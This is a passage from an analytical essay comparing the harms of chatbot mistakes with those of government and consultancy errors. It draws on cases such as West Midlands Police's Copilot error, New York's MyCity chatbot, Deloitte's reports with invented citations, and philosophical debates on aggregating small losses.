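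Although the briefing on the 16th left the inaccuracies out, Cooke thinks they "would of course have been in the gold and silver commanders’ minds" when they recommended the ban. (Gold and silver are the top two levels of command in a police operation.) It is unclear whether he means only the errors in the letter of the 10th or also those that first appeared in the later report. He gives no date for the Copilot search. If staff ran it before the 16th, the commanders could have believed the West Ham match had taken place when they made their recommendation.

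Even then, it probably made little difference. The sentence Cooke quotes from the report gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, with nothing about violence. It was also one of eight inaccuracies he lists, and several of the others were far more alarming. In the report, police accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, while the Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200.

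Cooke blames these other errors on confirmation bias and does not link any of them to AI. He says the police had formed a view of the fans and then overstated the evidence for it. Given that bias, they would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot.

The false match stayed in the report because of an ordinary failure to check it. Some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. A mistake from a colleague's faulty memory could have gone unnoticed for the same reason. A quick look at West Ham's past fixtures would have revealed either error.

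The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), describes the report's role differently. IOPC (2026) states that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The briefing could not have underpinned the decision on 16 October, but it may have underpinned the later decision to keep the ban. The IOPC is investigating five people, including the former chief constable and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether any of them should face disciplinary proceedings.

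The harm from the ban is also hard to compare with the harm from Robodebt. Fans missed a football match, a small loss for each of them. But a representative of a Jewish security charity had warned the police that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community, coming soon after a deadly attack on a Manchester synagogue. An institutional error can therefore cost each person almost no money but seriously damage a community's trust in the police.

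### How the chatbots' role came out

Both cases support a modest version of premise 4. Officials put chatbot output into official documents, and sometimes nobody checks it. But the AI's error doesn't seem to have decided the main outcome in either case.

Such errors may matter more often than these two cases suggest, because both came to light in unusual ways. In the grants case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used generative AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Even McDonald, whose name was on the cancellation letters, did not know that ChatGPT had been used. In Birmingham, inspectors collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people before they could contradict the chief constable.

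Routine decisions get no such scrutiny. Suppose a benefits officer asks a chatbot whether a particular kind of income counts towards a means test, gets the wrong answer and refuses a claim. The applicant receives a letter signed by a person and has no reason to suspect that AI was involved. The error is also more likely to change the outcome than in the cases of DOGE and West Midlands Police, which already knew roughly what they wanted to do. The officer had no prior view of the claim, and one wrong rule can settle it. Chatbot mistakes may therefore change official decisions more often than the famous cases suggest, but those cases can't be used to estimate how often.

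### Chatbots that governments offer the public

A chatbot on a government website belongs to both of the categories that the usual argument contrasts, AI assistants and public institutions. Members of the public ask it questions, as they do with ChatGPT, but a public body runs it and people may treat its answers as official.

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site that covers technology, found that it was giving them advice that would break the law if followed. Its answers included false statements that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot online, with a warning that its answers could be wrong.

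A business owner who followed that advice would have risked a penalty, but the tenant and the waiter would have suffered first. They had never used the chatbot and, like the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, could not have checked an answer they did not know about. Nobody seems to have counted how many owners acted on the advice, so the harm could have ranged from none to a great many lost tips.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a much larger test from 2026. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, gave language models more than 22,000 prompts based on the kind of questions people ask about public services, such as how to apply for universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. It then compared the answers with official sources. Many were correct, but the quality varied a lot, especially on specialised or less common questions.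 The models rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer, and their long answers often made the important facts hard to find.

Some of the wrong answers could have been expensive. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a family to court unnecessarily. A model from OpenAI gave the wrong rules for Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died. Its answer excluded anyone who received other benefits for the child. The allowance is worth a little over £20 a week, so an eligible family that didn't claim it because of this answer would lose more than £1,000 a year.

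The institute tested general-purpose models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, rather than a government's own chatbot. Most of the models named in the report are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems available in late 2026. They may still apply to the models governments will use, because the institute found that smaller models often did about as well as large ones at lower cost, and it advised public bodies not to rush into expensive ones. In January 2026 the British government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to develop AI assistants for public services.

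A government could make its chatbot more accurate than these models by restricting it to official guidance. But people probably check an answer less carefully when it appears on an official website. Wrong answers could therefore become less common while people act on a larger share of them, so the total harm could rise or fall.

### When the official answer is wrong

If an agency's chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, and they never apply, the agency has made no decision for them to appeal. They also don't get the legal protections that come with a refusal, such as notice, reasons and a hearing.

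Suing for the lost money is also difficult, at least in the United States. Estoppel is a legal rule that can stop people from going back on a statement after someone else has relied on it. Courts there very rarely apply it against the federal government. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a social security official wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible for a benefit, so she left without applying. The Supreme Court held that she could not recover the payments she had missed.

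A retired navy welder asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date rule, he followed it, and he lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the government to pay out money only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised payments to someone who earned that much.

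The rule is strict for good reason. If every official's mistake bound the government, a careless clerk could in effect rewrite the law, and agencies might stop giving advice at all. The concern is stronger for a chatbot, which could repeat one mistake to thousands of people. But the rule makes the person who trusted the government's mistaken advice bear the loss, which the government could often bear more easily.

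The officials in both cases were human. Someone who relied on a chatbot would probably have a weaker claim, because most chatbots come with a disclaimer and a court could find that a sensible user would have checked the answer. American courts are more sympathetic when the government tries to punish someone for doing what an official had told them was legal. A New York employer who took workers' tips on MyCity's advice might try that defence, but would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answer counts as an official's.

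Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada. Someone who lost the same amount because a US federal agency's chatbot misstated a benefit rule would probably get nothing. They would be worse off than Moffatt even though the government had not forced them to do anything, which complicates the usual argument. Premise 3 misses this kind of institutional harm because it is about mistakes that have legal force.

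Other countries are less strict. In Britain, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend compensation for people who lose money through bad official advice, although public bodies don't have to follow its recommendations.

Governments could also solve part of the problem by treating the date a chatbot gave someone a wrong answer as the date of their claim, and paying them from then. The date can be checked if the chatbot keeps a transcript, which benefits offices usually don't have for conversations in person.

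## Consultants' reports and policy papers with invented sources

Governments pay consultants to find out what is wrong with a public service and recommend fixes. If a consultant relies on a source that a chatbot made up, people who never see the report could suffer, though several steps would all have to occur first.

1. The false source supports a claim.
2. The claim supports a recommendation.
3. An official adopts the recommendation.
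4. People end up worse off than they would have been without it.

Journalists usually establish only that a source does not exist, but the harm depends on what the source was cited for. An invented study that supplies the key number in a budget could do a lot of damage, while an invented book cited for something everyone already accepts causes little beyond embarrassment.

### Deloitte's review of jobseeker penalties

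Australians on unemployment benefit usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Private employment agencies set most of these tasks. Since 2018 the government has used the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs mostly on automated software, to penalise people who don't complete them. People who miss tasks without a good reason collect demerits. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether the person can manage the tasks, the next failure costs a week's benefit and the one after that costs two weeks'. A third failure ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

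By late 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) knew that the software did not always follow the law. That December it hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$439,142 to review the system. Deloitte's team held 25 interviews and examined more than 150 documents, 370 of the system's rules and over 10,000 lines of code, according to briefings in DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of documents released under freedom of information law.

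Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system worked reliably or as the law required, and it could fully match only 23 percent of the rules to legislation. DEWR published a short statement of assurance and a 237-page final report on 14 August 2025.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte had cited a book he had never heard of and credited it to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He told the Associated Press that he suspected AI had invented it (Newsday, 2025). Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list that included two books Crawford never wrote and a law journal article that does not exist.

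A second, more serious list followed five days later. Deloitte had quoted the judge in Deanna Amato's test case against Robodebt. According to the emails in DEWR's *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte cited the quotation to paragraph numbers that the court's orders don't contain and misspelled the judge's name. In three places, it gave the case reference for an unrelated migration dispute.

### How the errors got through

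Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. DEWR had agreed that the team could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. While preparing the report for publication, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own chatbot to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

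DEWR had a chance to catch them too. On 1 July, seven weeks before the journalist's first enquiry, one of its officials sent Deloitte a list of problems with the footnotes. Three links led to missing pages and several others contained stray spaces. The official treated these as formatting errors. Checking the links would not have exposed the invented books attributed to Crawford, because those footnotes had no links.

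After the story broke, DEWR checked the references line by line and found more problems. It could not find an article attributed to the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, and Deloitte had cited sections of the Social Security Act that do not exist. Many other entries on DEWR's list of problems were ordinary slips, such as a wrong publication date, so the chatbots invented less than the length of the list suggests.

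Deloitte made other mistakes that have no obvious connection with chatbots. The original June version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) put the number of people whose payments were suspended in the last quarter of 2024 at about 194,670, "or on average, 48,667 per month". The monthly figure is the total divided by four, but a quarter has three months, so the average should have been about 64,890.

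Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed this in a letter reproduced in *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), writing that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. According to the Greens (2025), whose senators questioned Department of Finance officials, the department learned of the errors from the media.

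Rishniw demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment of its fee, and the firm repaid A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the total. In an October letter (Deloitte, 2025), its Australian chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), relaying the Australian Financial Review, reports that by December the partner responsible was leaving and the Department of Finance was checking the firm's other government work.

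DEWR published a corrected report on 3 October. That version also needed correcting, and DEWR's publication page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records that a new version replaced it on 3 February 2026.

### Could the findings stand without their sources?

Deloitte added a note to the corrected report saying that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*). The firm had an interest in that conclusion, but much of the evidence supports it. The main findings came from code, internal documents and interviews. Deloitte traced three known faults that had affected at least 1,326 people, and the evidence for those faults did not depend on any invented book. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, reached similar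 conclusions in a separate investigation.

Even the fake quotation was roughly right in substance. It had the judge say that officials need evidence of a debt before they reduce someone's entitlements, which is a reasonable lesson to draw from Robodebt. If an official had relied on it, they might well have protected jobseekers better.

Rudge objects that Deloitte was checking whether a government system followed the law, and a firm that invents a judge's words is "misstating the law to the Australian government". He also thinks Deloitte cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. Rishniw warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine "the substance and credibility of the analysis".

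Some of Deloitte's corrections support Rudge. The firm said chatbots had garbled citations while formatting them. If so, each false citation should have had a real source behind it. For one of the books falsely attributed to Crawford, Deloitte offered a plausible original, a real chapter she had co-written about law and machines. For the non-existent article on personal responsibility and the social security system, it offered a paper about how Australia's information commissioner organises its office. It is hard to see how formatting could turn one into the other. A more natural explanation is that somebody wrote the claim first and looked for a source later.

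The defence is also weaker for the finding that the system did not reflect "contemporary practice or theories" of regulation than it is for the findings about code. The finding about regulation relied most on outside reading. Deloitte listed a review of academic literature among its methods, and gave one of the invented books attributed to Crawford as an example of that literature.

They also have to take some of the evidence on trust. Deloitte's footnotes often cite interview records kept in its own files. DEWR marked several of these footnotes "accurate" while noting that the records were not publicly available. The footnotes may be accurate, but an outsider like Rudge could never have checked them.

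If Deloitte is correct that it could remove the false sources without changing any recommendations, the recommendations did not depend on those sources. That makes harm to jobseekers less likely, but it also raises doubts about the research Deloitte charged for.

### The unlawful penalties had a different cause

The system that Deloitte reviewed had seriously harmed people, and that harm is easy to confuse with the AI errors in Deloitte's report. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), before April 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the benefit of anyone who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. Nobody updated the software, and it went on cancelling payments automatically.

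Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their income support this way, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. Government lawyers had raised a possible problem in September 2023, but DEWR did not stop the cancellations for almost ten months. Another 45 people lost payments because the software continued a separate type of cancellation after DEWR had paused it. The Ombudsman noted that benefit payments were already below the poverty line and that losing them could be "catastrophic".

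By the end of 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). That averages about A$1,445 each. In a second report that December, the Ombudsman found that DEWR's approach to putting things right was not fair and reasonable. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, puts the number of unlawful cancellations far higher, at about 310,000 between 2020 and 2024.

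These were institutional errors of the kind described in premise 3, and they hurt people with very little money. But a fixed rule that no longer matched the law caused them, not a hallucination, and most of the harm occurred before DEWR hired Deloitte. The report also came too late to have led DEWR to stop the penalties.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR paused cancellations for persistently missing tasks |
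| 24 September 2024 | DEWR paused cancellations for failing to get back in touch within four weeks |
| 28 February 2025 | Deadline for Deloitte's first draft of its statement |
| 5 and 6 March 2025 | DEWR paused the remaining cancellations and the reductions |
| 18 June 2025 | Deloitte delivered its statement of assurance |
| 4 July 2025 | Deloitte delivered its final report |

Deloitte's draft was due a week before the March pauses, so its early findings may have contributed to them and helped spare people penalties.

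Deloitte's potentially most harmful advice, however, was that suspending the whole framework was not justified, because the system made relatively few errors for one that handled over 640,000 cases a month. Officials passed this advice on to the minister. DEWR kept the framework running, and The Point reports that people still receive around 2.7 million payment suspension notices a year.

That reasoning was questionable. Deloitte had also found that DEWR had no enforced process for systematically reviewing individual decisions, so many errors could have gone unnoticed. In one round of checks, DEWR reviewed 12,792 demerits, about 2 percent of those applied, and removed 361. At the same rate, about 20,000 of all 710,336 demerits would be wrong. The true number could be well below that, because DEWR concentrated its checks on areas with known problems. The Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning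 report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence* complains that Deloitte's remit excluded concerns about how inconsistently employment agencies suspend payments.

The advice against a full suspension would have been just as doubtful if every source had been real. It probably changed little, since the government supported compulsory tasks and DEWR believed it was legally obliged to run the framework. The false sources supported some claims and perhaps one finding, but there is no sign that they changed any official's decision.

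### The health workforce report in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page report by Deloitte on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which had cost just under C$1.6 million. That November the Independent, a local news outlet, found that some of the research cited in the report did not exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Deloitte credited real researchers with papers they had not written, and that some of the supposed co-authors said they had never worked together. Deloitte listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as a co-author of one such paper, but she had worked with only three of the six other people named.

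These false citations were potentially more harmful than the Australian ones because Deloitte used them in its cost-effectiveness analyses, which often depend on numbers from published studies. Suppose a province considers paying 1,000 nurses C$10,000 each to stay. The cost of keeping each extra nurse is

total bonuses ÷ number of nurses who would otherwise have left.

If a study suggests that 100 nurses would stay because of the bonus, the cost is C$100,000 per nurse. If the true number is 20, the cost is C$500,000 per nurse, and the province might do better to spend the money on training. An invented study could reverse a recommendation without anyone intending it.

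It is unclear whether that happened here. Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations, was correcting a small number of citations, and had used AI only to support some of the research citations. It may be right, but to know, readers would need to see each calculation redone without the false papers.

The government that commissioned the report lost office in October 2025. When Paoli wrote on 25 November, the new government had not publicly addressed the errors, the report was still online, and there was no news of a refund. Nobody seems to have traced a hiring decision, bonus or cut in services to one of the false papers, so their known effect is limited to the report's analysis and possibly its recommendations.

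### Governments' own papers

When a government writes a policy paper itself, no consultant has to persuade it, so a false source passes through fewer steps. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

South Africa's draft national AI policy cited invented sources, which was especially awkward given its subject. The minister responsible withdrew it in April 2026, during the public comment period. It was never adopted, so its false sources could not have affected anyone through the policy itself.

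In the United States, a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health in May 2025. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist, including two about drug advertising and children's medicines. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version. Some of the report's links contained text associated with OpenAI's software, which suggests someone used a chatbot. But Kennedy had been making similar arguments about children's medicines for years, so the false studies probably gave the commission extra support for a view it already held, as the invented football match in the West Midlands Police report did for the police.

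KPMG, PwC and Accenture published reports in 2026 that drew similar complaints about their sources. The reports were marketing material, and no known public decision relied on them.

### Slow influence and missing records

In these cases, consultancies and their government clients repeatedly missed errors that an academic or a journalist later found. None of the cases includes a measured harm to anyone who depends on a public service.

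The clearest loss is financial. If Deloitte's Australian report were worthless, the A$341,555 that DEWR did not get back would come to a little over one cent for each Australian. The Canadian report cost about C$3 for each resident of the province. These losses are spread across many people, and per person they are smaller than most losses people blame on chatbots' financial advice. So far, the recorded harm from consultancies' invented sources is closer to that of a bad answer about a savings account than to the ruined lives that the usual argument associates with consultancies.

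A defender of the argument can reply that reports influence policy slowly and that officials rarely record where an idea came from. The Australian case gives this reply some support. Deloitte made 46 recommendations, 28 of which DEWR classed as long-term, and suggested timetables of up to two years. DEWR is combining Deloitte's recommendations with those of the Ombudsman and a legal review in a single plan. If a new rule hurts jobseekers in 2027, it may be impossible to tell whether the rule came from a Deloitte paragraph with a false footnote.

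This is a good reason not to treat the absence of known victims as proof that there are none. It isn't evidence of harm, though, because unrecorded influence could also have been good. In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million for the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers who would consider people's circumstances before cutting their benefits. Deloitte had criticised the system's near-total reliance on automation, so its report, despite its invented sources, may have benefited welfare recipients by helping to secure that money, though the Ombudsman had pressed for similar changes. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, also used Deloitte's findings to argue for abolishing the framework in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*.

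The known cases also come from the small and unusual group of reports that governments published and outsiders read closely. Rudge spotted an invented book in a footnote because it was attributed to a colleague, and he could read the report only because DEWR had put it online. Governments keep a lot of consultants' advice confidential. If that advice contains an invented study, only the consultants and officials could notice, and they missed the errors in the published reports.

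## Weighing many small losses against a few grave ones

Someone with a complete record of the money people lost through mistakes by AI assistants and by public bodies would still have to compare a few hundred thousand people who each lost about a month's income with a few hundred million who each lost the price of a coffee. The obvious first step is to add up the money lost on each side.

### Adding up the money

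The total loss from either unreliable AI assistants or AI-informed decisions by governments and consultancies is the number of people exposed, multiplied by the chance of an error, the chance that someone acts on it and the average loss when they do.

If 500 million people ask a chatbot about money, a tenth of them get a wrong answer, a tenth of those act on it, and each of those loses $100, then 5 million people lose a total of $500 million. These inputs are invented, but the Harris survey suggests that about 5 million American adults would say a chatbot's advice had hurt their finances. Losses of $100 each can therefore add up to about as much money as was collected by Robodebt, one of the worst benefit scandals on record, which took A$751 million (roughly US$500 million).

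A government can do the same damage as a chatbot with fewer mistakes because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to act on them. The chance that officials enforce an error can be close to one. The Australian government collected money from about 88 percent of the people it billed for averaged debts. In the Harris survey, only 27 percent of those who had asked a chatbot about money had acted on the answer.

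The consumer total is also much less certain. If the error rate, the share of people who act and the average loss could each be off by a factor of three, the total could be off by a factor of 27.

### The same sum taken from poorer people

Losing A$2,000 hurts a casual worker more than it hurts a surgeon. Economists call the reason diminishing marginal utility: each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. A standard formula for the welfare *u* that someone gets from an income *c* is

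u = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η), or u = ln c when η = 1.

The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, applies this idea to groups of people:

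welfare weight = (median national income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3.

Officials first adjust incomes for household size, then multiply a group's gain or loss by its weight. A group on half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, so taking £100 from one of its members counts as a loss of about £250. Officials have to show the weighted figures next to the unweighted ones so that ministers can see how much the weights changed the result.

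The exponent 1.3 is one estimate of η, and others are equally credible. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists values from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0 to calculate how much less to value benefits that go to a richer future population.

Now imagine that the A$751 million came from one of two groups. The first has 381,000 people with incomes of A$25,000 a year, who lose A$1,971 each. The second has 200 million people with incomes of A$60,000, who lose A$3.76 each. Both incomes are assumptions. With η at 1, each person in the first group loses

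ln 25,000 − ln 23,029 ≈ 0.082

units of welfare, which comes to about 31,300 for the whole group. Each person in the second group loses about 0.000063 units, or about 12,500 for the group. The same money therefore does about 2.5 times as much harm when it comes from the first group.

The table gives the result for other values of η. It also separates the effect of the first group's lower incomes from the effect of each person losing more.

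| η | Effect of lower incomes | Effect of larger losses per person | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.4 | × 1.04 | × 2.5 |
| 1.3 | × 3.1 | × 1.05 | × 3.3 |
| 1.5 | × 3.7 | × 1.06 | × 4.0 |
| 2 | × 5.8 | × 1.09 | × 6.3 |

Almost all of the difference comes from poverty. Concentration adds little because A$1,971 is about 8 percent of a year's income, so the last dollar lost hurts only slightly more than the first.

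A larger total loss among consumers could easily close this gap. With η at 1, the 200 million people's combined loss of welfare would equal the first group's if each person lost A$9.40 instead of A$3.76. With η at 2, each would have to lose about A$23.50. Neither amount is unreasonable for a year of occasional bad answers.

But the single-digit multipliers depend on people being able to spread the loss over a year. Someone with no savings who lost A$1,971 out of one month's income would have A$112 left to live on. If that happened to everyone in the first group, the combined multiplier would be about 7 with η at 1 and more than 100 with η at 2. Many people repaid Robodebt in instalments, so the multiplier for the average recipient is probably closer to the one in the table. The table's multipliers would be far too low for families in the Dutch scandal who had to repay tens of thousands of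 euros.

### What the money leaves out

The calculation leaves out deaths, both the suicides that the royal commission linked to Robodebt and those that families blame on chatbots. It also leaves out harms that nobody has measured or can trace to a cause.

It also leaves out refunds, which makes Robodebt look worse than it was. The government eventually returned most of the money, whereas people who lose money through a chatbot's mistake usually get nothing back. In financial terms, many Robodebt recipients had made a long, involuntary loan, which could still be expensive. A person who put A$2,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest would pay about A$400 for each year they waited for the refund.

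Distress probably matters more than any of these financial adjustments. HM Treasury's guide has a unit for it, the wellbeing year or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Suppose a Robodebt notice made each of the 433,000 people who received an averaged debt one point less satisfied for a year. That figure is invented, but it isn't excessive for someone the government accused of cheating. To match it, each of 200 million chatbot users would have to be one point less satisfied for 19 hours. Hardly anyone would be that upset about losing A$4, and most would never know they had lost it.

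So a consumer total that matched Robodebt in money, even after weighting for income, would probably fall well short of it in misery.

### Counting the benefits as well

All of these totals count losses and ignore gains. Subtracting the gains could change which side ranks as more harmful. If 5 million people each lost $100 from chatbot advice and 7 million each gained $100, the net effect would be a gain of $200 million. The numbers of people come from the Harris survey, but the $100 is invented.

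Benefit systems also bring gains. Software can pay a claim in days when a clerk would have taken weeks, and recovering a genuine overpayment saves taxpayers money. Robodebt, however, cost the government more than it brought in. A well-run system that wrongly refused a few thousand claims but paid millions of others sooner might do more good than harm, and it would not lead to a royal commission.

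Whether to use the net or gross figure depends on the decision. A government considering a ban on financial advice from chatbots needs the net figure, since a ban would remove the good advice along with the bad. A developer deciding which error to fix first needs the gross figure. If ChatGPT can stop quoting the wrong tax limit without getting worse at anything else, the money it saves other users is irrelevant.

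Netting is also harder to justify when the gains and losses go to different people. A user who gains $50 from one answer and loses $10 from another is better off by $40, but a taxpayer's gain does not compensate a student with a false debt. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that both law and ordinary morality put avoiding harm ahead of providing benefits, because a serious physical injury interferes with almost anything a person might want to do. On that view, a million convenient answers about medicines would not simply cancel out one poisoning. The argument is much weaker for someone who has lost A$4, because so small a loss barely affects what they can do.

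### Losses too small to notice

The welfare calculation assumes that a loss of A$4 still matters a little. Many people would say that it doesn't matter at all, so 200 million such losses don't matter either. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly by asking whom one should help. Here, the question would be whether a regulator who could prevent only one set of losses should choose Robodebt's, of about A$2,000 each, or the A$4 losses of 200 million chatbot users.

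In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thought it a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who is attached to a machine, and each torturer turns the machine's switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as before.

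He also argued that a benefit can be real even if nobody could notice it. In his example, a thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have poured, nobody could feel the difference that one more pint makes. If an unnoticeable change can't make thirst any less bad, then 101 pints are no better than 100, and so on up to 1,000. This leads to the absurd conclusion that a man who drinks a whole pint is no less thirsty than one who drinks a tenth of a pint.

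Parfit made a similar point about small chances. An engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk that is taken only once. But if a nuclear reactor has many parts, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically every day, ignoring the risk will eventually lead to disaster. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discussed Parfit's argument in relation to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which may have harmed many people too slightly for them to notice.

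If Parfit is right, the regulator can't dismiss the chatbot users just because each of them lost so little, and should compare the totals. When the sums of money are equal, it should prevent Robodebt, because its victims were poorer. It might have reason to protect the chatbot users instead if their losses were many times larger.

The two cases differ in an important way, though, because the torturers' tiny shocks all land on the same thousand people, who end up in agony. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand different people. A million people feel a slight pain for eight hours, and nobody feels anything worse. Each Inflictor causes the same total pain as a harmless torturer whose shocks are just as noticeable, but McMahan thinks the Inflictor's act is less seriously wrong. He finds it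 hard to believe that the two would be equally wrong even if each Inflictor had five thousand victims. In his view, it also matters how badly off the victims are.

Chatbot errors that cost 200 million people A$4 each look much more like the acts of the Inflictors. Robodebt looks more like those of the harmless torturers, since many officials each played a small part in giving one person a large false debt. McMahan's objection is therefore a reason to prevent Robodebt rather than the chatbot errors, even if the consumer losses are somewhat larger in total, though he gives no rule for how much larger they would have to be to change that priority. He is also judging how wrong the torturers' acts are, which may differ from how bad the results are.

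Some small errors by AI assistants add up on the same person. If the $60,000 gap between women and men in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues is unjustified, each woman bears the sum of many small harms, like a victim whose torturer turned the switch many times.

### One person's complaint at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. His injuries won't get worse if they wait, but the pain will continue. Scanlon thought they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

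His explanation comes from contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. An act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on the basis of what it would do to them as individuals. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. The viewers can't combine their objections into a bigger one, because no single person misses more than 15 minutes.

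The regulator should then prevent Robodebt, whether the chatbot has 200 million users or 2 billion, because a person on benefits who loses A$2,000 has a much stronger complaint than a person who loses A$4. This is probably the reasoning behind the usual argument, at least for people who say that a thousand annoyed airline passengers don't add up to one ruined life.

In a blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted that Scanlon's example fits most people's moral convictions, though he could imagine some Harvard philosophers rescuing Jones straight away.

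A more serious problem is that the theory ignores numbers even when the individual losses are nearly equal. Suppose a chatbot's mistake cost a million people A$1,900 each, an official's mistake cost one person A$2,000, and all of them were equally poor. Nobody in the million has a complaint as strong as that one person's, so the theory seems to imply that the regulator should save the one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar case that Parfit used against Scanlon. Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless someone helps. One option lets Blue live to 70 and does nothing for the others. The other lets everyone, including Blue, live to 35. If only individual complaints count, Blue should get the extra 40 years, which Parfit thought was clearly false.

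Scanlon's supporters can pair off equally strong complaints from each side and favour the side with complaints left over. This gives the sensible result that a lifeguard should save five swimmers instead of one. They could also treat A$1,900 and A$2,000 as equal because the amounts are so close. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, thinks Scanlon's own solution fails, but argues that a theory built on individuals can still justify adding up their claims. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, admits that his formulation of the theory now seems to him to have "some serious problems", but he still believes in its underlying idea that people should be able to justify what they do to everyone it affects.

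The theory is also difficult to apply to rare injuries. Suppose again that wrong health answers seriously harm one in a million of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users. Before anyone is hurt, each user can complain only of a one-in-a-million risk, which is a weaker complaint than losing A$2,000. Afterwards, 230 people have been badly injured, and each has a stronger complaint than most Robodebt recipients. A contractualist would probably prevent Robodebt first if they compared the risks, but the chatbot's errors first if they compared the injuries. So even someone who refuses to add up small losses can't assume that preventing the government's mistakes should take priority.

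### Trading headaches for lives

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends the conclusion Scanlon wanted to avoid. He argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death, and that killing an innocent person to prevent that many headaches would be permissible.

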